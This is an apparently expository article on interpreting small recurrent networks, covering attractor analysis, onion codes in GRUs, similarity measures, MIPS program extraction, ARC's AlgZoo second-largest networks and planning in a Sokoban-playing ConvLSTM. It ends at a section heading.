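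They then trained vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs with 64 to 256 units to remember an angle or to track a changing one. The trained networks held the angle on a slow ring or, less often, on a slow doughnut-shaped surface. Most of the rings contained separate fixed points, alternately attracting and repelling, and their number varied a lot between networks. The memory errors stayed within the bound over the 256 steps of a training trial. Networks that performed equally well over that time could still differ greatly later, because the stored angle drifts to a nearby attracting point. It can end up 45 degrees off if the ring has four evenly spaced attracting points, but only 15 degrees off if it has twelve.

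A description in words can avoid this failure by including a time limit, as in "The network holds any angle for the length of a trial, then drifts slowly towards the nearest of twelve resting points." The reader also needs a number for the speed of the drift, which is tiny in some networks. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports a maximum drift of around 0.001 to 0.0001 in networks with a built-in form of normalisation, across different sizes and random starts.

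The argument covers only networks that are already near a continuous attractor. Ságodi and colleagues trained their networks with noise in the hidden state and a linear output layer, both of which restrict the solutions that training can find. They point out that oscillators, whose state keeps changing, can also store a graded quantity, as in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023), though reading it out may require a nonlinear output layer.

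### How the state gets from A to B

A list of stable states leaves out what makes the network move between them. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2018) studies a two-channel version of the memory task, in which the network has four combinations to store. At each step it receives either a positive or negative pulse on one of the two channels, or no pulse. Each of the four combinations needs a rule for each of these five inputs, which makes 20 rules for what should happen next. The four stable states account for only the four rules in which no pulse arrives and the stored combination stays the same.

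Ceni and colleagues use an excitable network attractor, which is a map of the stable states and the routes between them. A route runs from A to B if a push of limited size can move the network's state from A into the region where it settles at B. The size of the smallest such push is the route's threshold. In a two-unit network they designed by hand, one switch needed a push of 0.49 and the reverse switch needed 1.39. An unwanted switch that changed both stored signals at once needed only slightly more, 1.42.

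They also trained echo state networks of 500 units, in which the internal connections are random, training adjusts only the output layer, and the output is fed back in. In one network that performed well, the four stable states lay in a plane, and the network's state stayed close to that plane nearly all the time. The activity would therefore look two-dimensional in a standard statistical summary. But the input switched memories by pushing the state out of the plane, so keeping only those two dimensions would discard the switching mechanism.

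Another network made a visible mistake around step 13,200 of a test. It had six stable states, two more than the task needs. It should have produced (−1, −1), but its state moved into one of the extra ones and it produced (−0.84, −0.40). The map explained the error by showing that the route from the correct state to the faulty one was easy to trigger.

Two further networks had learned the task about equally well, but one failed when the experimenters added noise with a standard deviation of 0.08, while the other did not fail until 0.14. The map of the less robust network contained two unwanted routes that were absent from the other's map. Two networks are only an illustration, but their training scores did not show the difference.

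One sentence covers all 20 rules: "A pulse on either channel replaces that channel's stored signal and leaves the other alone." A description in words is therefore enough to fix the failure for correct behaviour, but predicting the mistakes requires the whole map, including its numerical thresholds.

### The cost of finding every fixed point

The faulty network also shows the danger of an incomplete list of stable states. The usual search starts from many states and records the stable ones it finds, so it can't guarantee that the list is complete.

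For some networks, a researcher could in principle find every fixed point. Suppose each unit's output is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. Every unit is then either on or off, and the update rule is linear for any one combination of on and off units. For each combination, the researcher can solve the equations for a fixed point and check whether the solution has the same units on. But N units have 2^N combinations, so a network of 100 units would require solving about 10^30 sets of equations, which is far too many.

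Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, proved that there are far fewer sets of equations to solve if the network is also low-rank, meaning that its recurrent connections can move the state in only a few dimensions. With a rank of 2, the state stays on a plane, and each unit's threshold is a straight line across it. A hundred lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 pieces, so there are at most 5,051 sets of equations to solve, each with two unknowns. For N units and a rank of R, the number grows roughly as N^R, which is polynomial in the number of units but rises steeply with rank. For 100 units and a rank of 10, the limit is about 19 trillion.

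Better words do not help here. A description that omits a stable state because nobody found it will read exactly like a complete one.

### Several items in the same direction

State descriptions often take the form "this direction in the hidden state stands for that item". Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found small networks that do not store items this way. They trained GRUs of 48 to 1,024 units to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. The smallest networks repeated 95 per cent of sequences correctly, and those with 128 units or more were essentially perfect. When reading ends, the hidden state has to contain the entire sequence. There are about 20 trillion sequences of nine tokens, so naming a state for each would be impractical.

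The first hypothesis was that each position in the sequence has its own directions. To test it, the experimenters ran a network on two sequences and copied the directions for certain positions from one hidden state into the other. If the hypothesis was right, the network should then output the corresponding mixture of the two sequences. They used a training procedure to find the directions most likely to produce this result. The second hypothesis was that the directions hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. Both hypotheses worked for large networks and failed completely for the smallest.

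The gates in the small networks suggested a third possibility. In a network of 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so the network wrote each token into its state at a smaller magnitude than the one before. In a network of 1,024 units, different groups of gates closed abruptly at different positions, which gave each token its own part of the state.

Decimal notation works in a similar way. The number 725 holds the sequence 7, 2, 5 in a single quantity, and the size of each part marks its position. You can read out the sequence by taking the largest part, 700, subtracting it, writing down 7, and continuing with 25. Changing the middle digit from 2 to 9 means adding 10 × (9 − 2), which gives 795. In the GRUs, each token has its own direction, which is the same at every position, and its size marks its place in the sequence. During the repeat phase, the strongest token determines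 the output. The network then receives that output as its next input and removes the token from its state, which leaves the next one strongest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

They tested it with the same kind of edit as in the decimal example. To replace the token at position j, they added

s(j) × (E(new) − E(old))

to the hidden state. Here E is a learned vector for each token, and s(j) is a learned scale that depends on the position, mainly through an exponential term. The table gives the percentage of edits after which the network produced the intended sequence.

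| Where the edit assumes the tokens are | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Separate directions for each neighbouring pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Same directions, different sizes (onion) | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

When the experimenters removed the learned dependence on position, accuracy at 64 units fell from 87 to 21 per cent. The first two methods worked on small networks trained without their own outputs as input, so the zeros in the table are probably not a fault of the methods. But the onion edit also works on large networks that have separate directions, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. The evidence that the small networks use one is that the first two methods fail on them and the onion edit succeeds.

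The network probably uses the onion code because it lacks space. Storing 30 symbols with a separate direction for each of nine positions would take 270 distinguishable directions in a state of 64 numbers, while the onion code needs only 30. The code suits recall in order but would work poorly for items that a network must look up at random. Csordás and colleagues found it only in small GRUs on this one task, and their results don't show whether larger models use anything like it.

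Such a network can be described correctly by a rule: "It writes each token more faintly than the last, then repeatedly outputs the strongest and removes it." No statement of the form "The third token is in this direction" is correct for it. The rule in words is enough to correct the explanation, but editing a particular state requires the formula, which has 2,176 learned numbers for a network with 64 units.

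### Do networks trained on the same task share a description?

Even a good explanation would be of limited use if it applied to only one trained network. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-channel memory task, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. They varied the type of RNN, the activation function, the size, the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and the random initialisation.

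They first compared the geometry of the hidden states by measuring how well a linear transformation could align two networks' responses to the same inputs. By this measure, the networks clustered by type and activation function. In one comparison, an untrained network resembled a trained one more closely than two trained networks with different activation functions resembled each other. Similar geometry is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute in the same way.

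The arrangement of fixed points was much more consistent across network types. For the memory task, the researchers drew a graph for each network, with fixed points as nodes and links showing the chance of moving from one to another. These graphs were very similar across all types. In the sine-wave task, each frequency had one fixed point with a mildly unstable rotation around it. All types also developed approximate line attractors for adding up a signal. Vanilla RNNs stored the total along one direction, while gated networks spread it over many.

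This supports the idea that one sentence can describe many networks even when their numerical details differ. But the graphs can be compared only if they have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the memory networks with an unusual number, which made up fewer than 10 per cent. The ring networks of Ságodi and colleagues would have failed that requirement. They all have different numbers of stable states, although "a slow ring that holds an angle" describes most of them.

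*Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares networks without finding their fixed points. DSA takes recordings of each network's hidden states and joins each state to a series of earlier ones, so that a single matrix per network can predict the next step fairly well even though the network is nonlinear. It then rotates or reflects one network's matrix to match the other's as closely as possible, and uses the remaining mismatch as the distance between the two networks.

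On 240 networks trained on the three-channel memory task, geometry again separated the types of RNN, while the DSA distances were close to zero. The researchers also tested the opposite case by simulating systems with two attractors, a line attractor or a single resting point, and tuning the inputs until the average paths of all three looked the same. DSA distinguished the three systems where geometry could not, because the noise in individual runs fades or persists differently in each. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) presents a version of the method that needs less computation.

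DSA produces a distance between two networks, which can suggest that one explanation will serve for both but doesn't supply that explanation. Even the suggestion is open to dispute, because *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that DSA can separate equivalent systems and match systems that are not equivalent. The paper defines two systems as equivalent if relabelling the states of one turns its update rule into the other's. For example, "halve the number" and "divide the number by eight" are equivalent, because cubing every state of the first system gives the second. DSA can separate such systems because it allows only rotations and reflections, whereas cubing stretches the states unevenly.

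In one test, they disguised a simple shrinking rule with stronger and stronger relabellings. The DSA distance between the original and the disguised version rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8, while the distance measured by their own method stayed below about 0.08. But their method searches only a set of relabellings that the user supplies, and in these tests the set always contained the right one. A researcher comparing two trained networks would have to guess which set contains it.

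Equivalent systems can also converge at different speeds. Dividing an error of 8 by eight at each step brings it below 0.01 in four steps, while halving it takes ten. An explanation shared by the two systems would still need a different number for each.

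## Can a small recurrent network be reduced to a short program or a few sentences?

A computer can reduce some small networks to programs without human help. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called MIPS, which trains an RNN on a simple task and then turns the trained network into a Python program. It succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. A short program is usually easy to put into words.

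### From hidden states to Python

MIPS relies on the network behaving like a finite state machine, a device with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input. For example, a machine that tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s needs only two states. Each 1 switches it to the other state, and each 0 leaves the state unchanged. An RNN's hidden state can vary continuously, but the states it visits may gather in a few tight clusters. Each cluster can then serve as one state of the machine.

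MIPS first looks for the smallest network that does the task perfectly. It trains larger and larger networks, with five random starts for each size, until one gets every test example right, then searches for a smaller one that also works.

MIPS then simplifies the weights. Rotating or stretching the hidden state doesn't change the outputs if the weights applied to it change to match, so many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs. MIPS picks a set in which the units interact as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

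Next, MIPS runs the network on many examples and looks for a pattern in the hidden states. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states formed four clusters, one for each combination of two bits. For tasks with whole numbers, the states may lie on a regular grid. Suppose they fall at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so each state equals 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. MIPS can then replace each state with its value of k.

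The update rule is now a table of bits or whole numbers, and MIPS searches for the shortest formula that reproduces it. For binary addition, the two bits were the output digit and the carry. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers and b is the carry, the program sets the output to 1 when b + c + d is odd, and sets the new carry to 1 when b + c + d is more than 1. This is the method children learn at school, in which they add the two digits and the carry, write down the last digit of the total, and carry the rest. Michaud and colleagues proved that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, but the proof does not cover the network, which could still fail on numbers longer than those in its tests.

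Simplifying the weights makes the resulting program much easier to put into words. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, MIPS produced a correct program with or without this step. Without it, the program consisted of five tangled formulas with constants such as 190 and 480. With it, the program had five variables that pass the recent inputs along and an output that adds them up.

### The 30 tasks that failed

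All 62 networks did their tasks perfectly, because Michaud and colleagues left out any task that their RNNs had failed to learn. MIPS therefore failed to translate 30 networks that worked. Their tasks were not hard to describe, and included finding the largest number so far and finding the smallest. The language model GPT-4 Turbo wrote correct programs for 11 of these 30 tasks using only examples of inputs and outputs.

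MIPS failed when its last two steps could not turn a network's hidden states or update rule into exact tables and short formulas. Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes. Some networks were close to being finite state machines, but noise or curvature in the update rule put a few wrong numbers in the table. A person could guess the intended formula from such a table, but MIPS needs one that fits every entry. Other networks, such as those that output the most frequent number so far, stored information in continuous quantities that form no clusters.

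The list of tasks fits this account. Fourteen of the 32 successes require the network only to repeat an item or add items, which a linear update rule can do. Ten of the 30 failures involve arithmetic that wraps around, such as addition in base 5 or a running total that returns to zero at 7. Another five require finding a maximum, a minimum or a majority. Michaud and colleagues report that many of the failures were narrow, so a better version of the method might translate more of these networks.

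Automaton extraction is an older way to get a finite state machine out of an RNN, and it does not need such tidy clusters. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) applies it to networks that accept or reject strings of symbols. A learning algorithm tries chosen strings on the network and builds a machine that agrees with the results. It then searches for a string on which the machine and the network disagree, corrects the machine, and repeats. The search also found mistakes in networks with perfect test scores. But a finite machine can't copy every rule. To check brackets nested to any depth, for example, it would need a new state for each depth.

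### Finding the second-largest number

If the inputs can be any real numbers, the hidden states need not fall into a finite set. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks. It covers RNNs and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights. *AlgZoo* analyses three RNNs in detail, all trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, so the correct answer for the list 0.3, 1.2, 0.7 is "third".

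Their update rule is

h(t+1) = ReLU(W h(t) + w x(t)).

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The hidden state h starts at zero. W holds the recurrent weights, and w holds the input weights. After reading the last number, the network uses a third set of weights to score each position, and its answer is the position with the highest score.

| Units | Length of list | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy of a version built by hand |
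|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 units) |

When there are only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The two-unit network that ARC built by hand finds its position by subtraction. One unit ends up with the second number minus the first, the other with the first minus the second, and ReLU sets whichever is negative to zero. If the second minus the first is positive, the network outputs "first"; otherwise it outputs "second".

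The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights don't match perfectly. Because a ReLU network is linear for any one combination of on and off units, the plane of possible inputs divides into regions, six in this case. In each region, the difference between the two scores is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. If they were equal, the network would always be right. In four regions they are unequal, but in a direction that can't cause mistakes. In the other two, they differ by about 1 part in 2,048, and the network makes mistakes when the inputs are almost equal.

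We can calculate the error rate from the mismatch of 1 in 2,048, which tilts the boundary between the network's two answers by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong in two thin wedges, one on each side of the circle, which together span about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π radians in a full circle. The inputs are drawn from a normal distribution, so every direction is equally likely, and the network should be wrong about once in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 13,000, attempts. The measured rate is very close to this.

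### Counting what remains surprising

ARC judges such an explanation by how much it leaves to coincidence. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* sets out the method, which adds two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Both quantities are measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin toss carries one bit. An explanation that relies on many unexplained facts about the network scores badly on the first, and a vague explanation scores badly on the second.

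ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves feed into a final gate. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| … and the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
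| … and every AND in one half pairs with an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is easy to put into words: "One half always computes the opposite of the other, and the final gate outputs TRUE if either half does." However, the scores depend on which alternatives we consider. Specifying the OR gate takes one bit only if we assume that the sole alternative was an AND gate.

For the two-unit network, ARC used 14 bits to check the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four recurrent weights was larger than 1 in absolute value. It used another 4 bits to find which of a₀ and a₁ was larger in four regions, and 22 bits for the close match in the other two regions. Almost nothing remained to explain, so the total was about 40 bits.

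ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. By this standard, a look-up table can explain a network that has memorised unrelated facts well enough, provided no explanation with less surprise exists. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation behind the two-unit network, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. It therefore regards this network as fully understood.

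Checking every region would be too wasteful even for the four-unit network, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to reduce the number of checks. ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands this network too, but is less sure.

### A loop that one sentence describes

The 16-unit network has too many regions for this approach, so ARC looked for units that it could understand separately. Two of them, units 2 and 4, receive almost no signal from the other units. If we call their values a and b, their rule is approximately

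a(t+1) = ReLU(a(t) + b(t))

b(t+1) = ReLU(x(t) − a(t) − b(t)).

Both start at zero. With the inputs 0.3, 1.2 and 0.7, they behave as follows:

| Input | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The sum of units a and b is the largest number so far. At each step, unit a is set to the old sum, S, and unit b to the amount, if any, by which the new number, x, exceeds S. The new sum is therefore S + ReLU(x − S), which is x when x is larger and S otherwise. If all the inputs are negative, the sum stays at zero. This happens in about one list in 1,024, since each of the ten numbers is as likely to be negative as positive.

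One sentence describes this feedback loop exactly: "The first unit stores the largest positive number up to the previous step, and the second stores how much the latest number adds to it." This rule description lets a reader predict any number of steps, as well as the effect of interventions. For example, if someone changes the state from (1.2, 0) to (0.5, 0) and the next input is 0.7, the sentence and the equations both give (0.5, 0.2).

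The fixed-point method would find only part of this. With the input held at zero, every state (a, 0) with a at or above zero is a fixed point, so the pair has a line attractor. But at any of these points with a above zero, the input Jacobian is zero, because an input has no effect unless it exceeds the stored maximum. Someone who relied on the linear approximation would wrongly conclude that no input can change the memory.

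The sentence would describe the network exactly if the weights were 1 and −1. The trained weights are only close to those values, so small errors can compound over the ten steps.

### Where the account breaks down

Three more units build on the pair. Unit 7 measures how far the latest number falls short of the maximum so far. Unit 6 makes the same comparison, but its maximum leaves out the number just before the latest one. Unit 1's maximum leaves out the number before that.

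These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for the task because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest. In the list 0.3, 1.2, 0.7, leaving out 1.2 lowers the maximum to 0.7, while leaving out either of the others has no effect. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time.

The trained network may not work in the same way as the one ARC built, which has 22 units instead of 16. ARC has described five of the trained units, but it has not matched most of the 16 to units in its own design. Most of the other 11 have strong connections to many units, so they can't be studied a few at a time.

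ARC also treated weights near 1 as exactly 1 and weak connections as absent, without working out how much error this introduces. The error matters more for units that depend on other approximated units. In a network that is wrong 4.7 per cent of the time, these small discrepancies may decide whether an answer is right.

Checking the regions one by one isn't feasible either. Sixteen units over ten steps have 160 on-or-off settings, which allow up to 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, combinations. Most never occur, but ARC notes that the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, which for an RNN means the number of steps. If each weight takes 32 bits, the 432 weights take 13,824 bits, and training can't have used more bits of optimisation than that. In a network with exponentially many regions, an explanation that uses even one bit per region would exceed this limit long before it covered them all.

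Two readers have since taken the analysis further. In the discussion of ARC's *AlgZoo*, one fitted a formula to the recurrent signals that reach units 1, 6, 7 and 8:

signal ≈ aₙ(δ) · M + bₙ(δ) · max(S, 0).

Here M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is the number of steps since the largest appeared. The coefficients aₙ and bₙ differ between units and change with δ. The formula accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variation (R²) in these signals, though only about 95 per cent in some subsets of the data. It is a good state description, but the reader had only a partial account of how the weights produce these values, had not examined ten of the other units, and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

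Martin Keane studied the whole network and found that disabling almost any unit greatly reduced accuracy, so the network uses nearly all of them. When Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100 per cent, which suggests that the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Keane also found that the hidden state moves along a spiral, and its angle indicates a position in the list. A smaller shift distinguishes the position of the largest number from that of the second-largest.

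The clock image is helpful, but turning it into exact predictions required many separate cases. Keane worked out which units are on at each step and combined the later steps into one matrix. A list of ten numbers needs 90 of these matrices, one for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. When the largest number comes first, the matrices' biggest eigenvalues have sizes between 0.76 and 1.05, so disturbances mostly fade or persist, but when the second-largest comes first, the range is 1.37 to 2.91 and disturbances can grow. Keane had earlier described the account as lengthy, with "a fair amount of hand waving".

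### Predicting accuracy without running the network

ARC has challenged other researchers to produce a good mechanistic estimate for the 16-unit network. A mechanistic estimate is a figure for a network's performance deduced from its weights, without sampling its outputs. A very crude estimate would be 10 per cent accuracy, because the network chooses among ten positions. The error rate of 1 in 13,000 for the two-unit network is a very good estimate. It took only a handful of calculations, whereas measuring an error that rare would take tens of thousands of trials.

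It is hard to estimate the 16-unit network's accuracy more efficiently than by sampling. The expected squared error of an average over N random trials is the variance of a single trial divided by N. For a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, 10,000 trials typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, without any understanding of how the network works. ARC's challenge is to deduce the accuracy at least as precisely, on average, with the same amount of computing. Since a method could get one network right by luck, ARC suggests testing it on many copies of the network with noise added to their weights.

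ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out why this might be possible. ARC conjectures, in what it calls the matching sampling principle, that every network has an explanation about as long as its weights or shorter that lets a mechanistic estimate match sampling. An explanation could satisfy a simple version of the principle just by containing the answer, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for a range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

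In ARC's usage, a "mechanistic" method cannot extrapolate from samples alone. In one of ARC's examples, a rough analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the first hundred inputs tried. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method may count only those hundred cases as 1s, and must keep its estimate of 0 for all other inputs until it finds a reason in the weights why they should also give 1.

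ARC has beaten sampling at estimating the average output of wide feed-forward networks with random, untrained weights. The algorithm in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with the known distribution of the inputs. It then calculates, layer by layer, the average activations, how the activations vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve, all without running an input through the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it matched sampling's accuracy in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

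The 16-unit network is harder because it is both trained and recurrent. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the algorithm keeps only the simplest departures from a bell curve, but training can make some of the complicated ones important. An RNN also applies the same weights at every step, which ARC expects to make even random RNNs much harder than random feed-forward networks.

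The challenge still appears to be open. Later in 2026, ARC launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, but only for random feed-forward networks. In its announcement, ARC called the problem for trained networks challenging "even for tiny models". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director gave less than even odds that finding an explanation of a trained network's behaviour is not much harder than training it.

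### Is this standard too strict?

Most people who want an explanation of a network are not trying to calculate its accuracy from the weights. The one-sentence description of the running-maximum pair would serve someone repairing it well. Describing the review networks as keeping a running score was also useful, although nobody derived an error rate from that description. ARC says that "interpretability" is perhaps not the best description of its approach, and that partial success could still have practical uses.

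But a looser standard can be too easy to meet. "The network finds the position of the second-largest number" correctly predicts 95.3 per cent of the 16-unit network's answers, and anyone could write it without looking at the weights. It fails on the other 4.7 per cent, which are the cases someone would most want explained. A standard based on calculating the accuracy requires the explanation to account for the mistakes as well.

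This matters most for rare failures. ARC gives the example of a disaster that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The disaster then has a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸, so detecting it by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ trials. A short description of the three conditions in words makes the calculation possible, because someone who knew them could estimate each probability separately, with about three million trials in all.

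ARC does not generally expect its explanations to be readable, though. They may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would read them instead. A mechanistic estimate can therefore succeed where a verbal explanation fails, and vice versa. Wu and colleagues can predict the average output of a wide random network very precisely, but their method doesn't explain in words how that network works. One sentence describes the running-maximum pair very well, but nobody has a competitive estimate for the network that contains it. ARC's unmet challenge is good evidence that nobody fully understands a recurrent network with 432 weights, but it doesn't show how much of that network a longer description in words might capture.

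## Can planning by repeated internal steps be described in words?

A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban has 1.29 million weights, about 3,000 times as many as ARC's 16-unit network, but researchers can describe a larger part of its loop in words. One reason is that its hidden state has the same layout as the game board, so words like "left", "box" and "path" fit it well.

In Sokoban, a player moves around a grid with walls and has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Most levels in these studies have four boxes and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

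The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels and a small penalty for every move. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a program for looking ahead. Its hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using small tables of weights, called kernels, that are the same for every square. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The hidden state carries over between ticks and between moves.

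### Time to think

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested whether more ticks help by giving the network "thinking steps", in which it processed the opening board again while the player stood still. Six thinking steps, or 18 extra ticks, raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, report that the same network's share rose from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent on medium levels and from 42.8 to 49.7 per cent on hard ones. With 16 steps, the gain was slightly smaller.

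The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where an early push looks good but does harm. The network solved some levels only when given six thinking steps. Without those steps, it pushed the first box on these levels onto a target about four moves too early.

The network also gained time on its own by sometimes walking the player in a circle without touching a box, even though every move reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five moves, and adding six thinking steps removed about three-quarters of the early ones. When the experimenters replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the player then followed its original route for at least 30 moves in at least 60 per cent of the levels.

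So the extra ticks do something useful, but these results don't show what. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished a plan, a sequence of future actions, from a search, which compares several plans by their predicted outcomes and picks one. "The network contains a plan" is a state description, while "the network searches" is a rule description. They considered their evidence from inside the network conclusive for a plan but very weak for a search.

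### Arrows on the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained another network of the same design and read its plans with linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict some fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe took the 32 numbers that a layer holds there and predicted which way the player would next push a box off that square, if at all. Another predicted from which side the player would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests that the activations at each square hold that square's part of the plan.

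Drawing the predictions as arrows on the board shows how the plan forms. Chains of arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. Some chains followed a route that turned out to be blocked, and a longer route then replaced it. When the network had five thinking steps, the arrows matched its later moves increasingly well over the 15 extra ticks. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network's method resembles a bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at once, but they based this on inspecting examples.

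They had firmer evidence that the plan controls the player. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then edited the hidden state so that the probe read "never" along the short route and an arrow pointed onto the long one. Edits to the third layer sent the player the long way in 98.8 per cent of trials and a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8 per cent of trials for the player and 4.1 per cent for the box.

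The network also revises its plan constantly. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues edited their network to force a roundabout route in a nearly empty level. The player followed it for the four moves that the edits lasted, then switched to a simpler route. If the network had just been playing back a stored route, the player would have kept following the roundabout one.

This revision can continue from one move to the next. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained Sokoban networks that run through their layers only once per move. The best two-layer networks solved 98.5 per cent of test levels if they carried their hidden state from move to move, but 53 per cent if they did not. A two-layer network started with less complete plans than a four-layer one but caught up over the next few moves.

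It seems easier to find out what such a network represents than how it updates those representations. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without showing them what Bush and colleagues had found. The agents recovered 8.3 of 11 findings on average. They did best on findings about what the hidden state represents, and they missed that the network plans from both ends.

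### How the loop builds a plan

To find the update rule, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the channels and kernels directly. They classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which hold the plan. For example, a "box right" channel is active on the squares from which the player will push a box to the right. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term ones cover moves 10 to 50. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first push.

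The kernels build the plan through several processes, which run side by side:

1. **Starting.** Kernels that read the board activate a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading towards each target.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels lengthen each path by a square at a time, both forwards and backwards. Some continue in a straight line, while others pass the activity to a channel for a different direction, which makes a turn. The straight-line kernels are stronger, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight on.
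3. **Stopping.** Targets, walls and boxes add negative amounts to the path channels, which keeps paths from running past them.
4. **Backtracking.** A path that runs into a wall gets a negative activation there. The extension kernels spread negative values along a path just as they spread positive ones, so the path weakens back to the last junction, where another direction can then grow.
5. **Choosing.** On each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest is left.
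6. **Acting.** The plan for the boxes passes to channels for the player, which also find a way to the box. A last group of channels picks out the arrow on the player's own square, and this becomes the move.

In one level, a path growing backward from the target took a wrong turn and hit a wall. Negative activation spread back from the wall, the path weakened, and a different branch connected with the path from the box. When the experimenters forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network did not backtrack and its plan went through the wall.

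The choosing process uses feedback to turn a small difference into a decision. Suppose the activations on a square are 0.55 for "down" and 0.45 for "right". At each update, each value becomes 1.5 times itself minus half the other, limited to the range 0 to 1. The pair then goes to (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, 0.3), (0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0), where it stays. The gap doubles at each update until the values reach the limits.

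The real network behaved similarly in a level with two equally good routes. Both were visible in its channels at first, but the route that began with "down" soon suppressed the other because "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right". When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active. The 2024 study lacked this kind of evidence for search, which shows that the network holds two plans at once and has a mechanism for choosing between them.

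### Testing the short version

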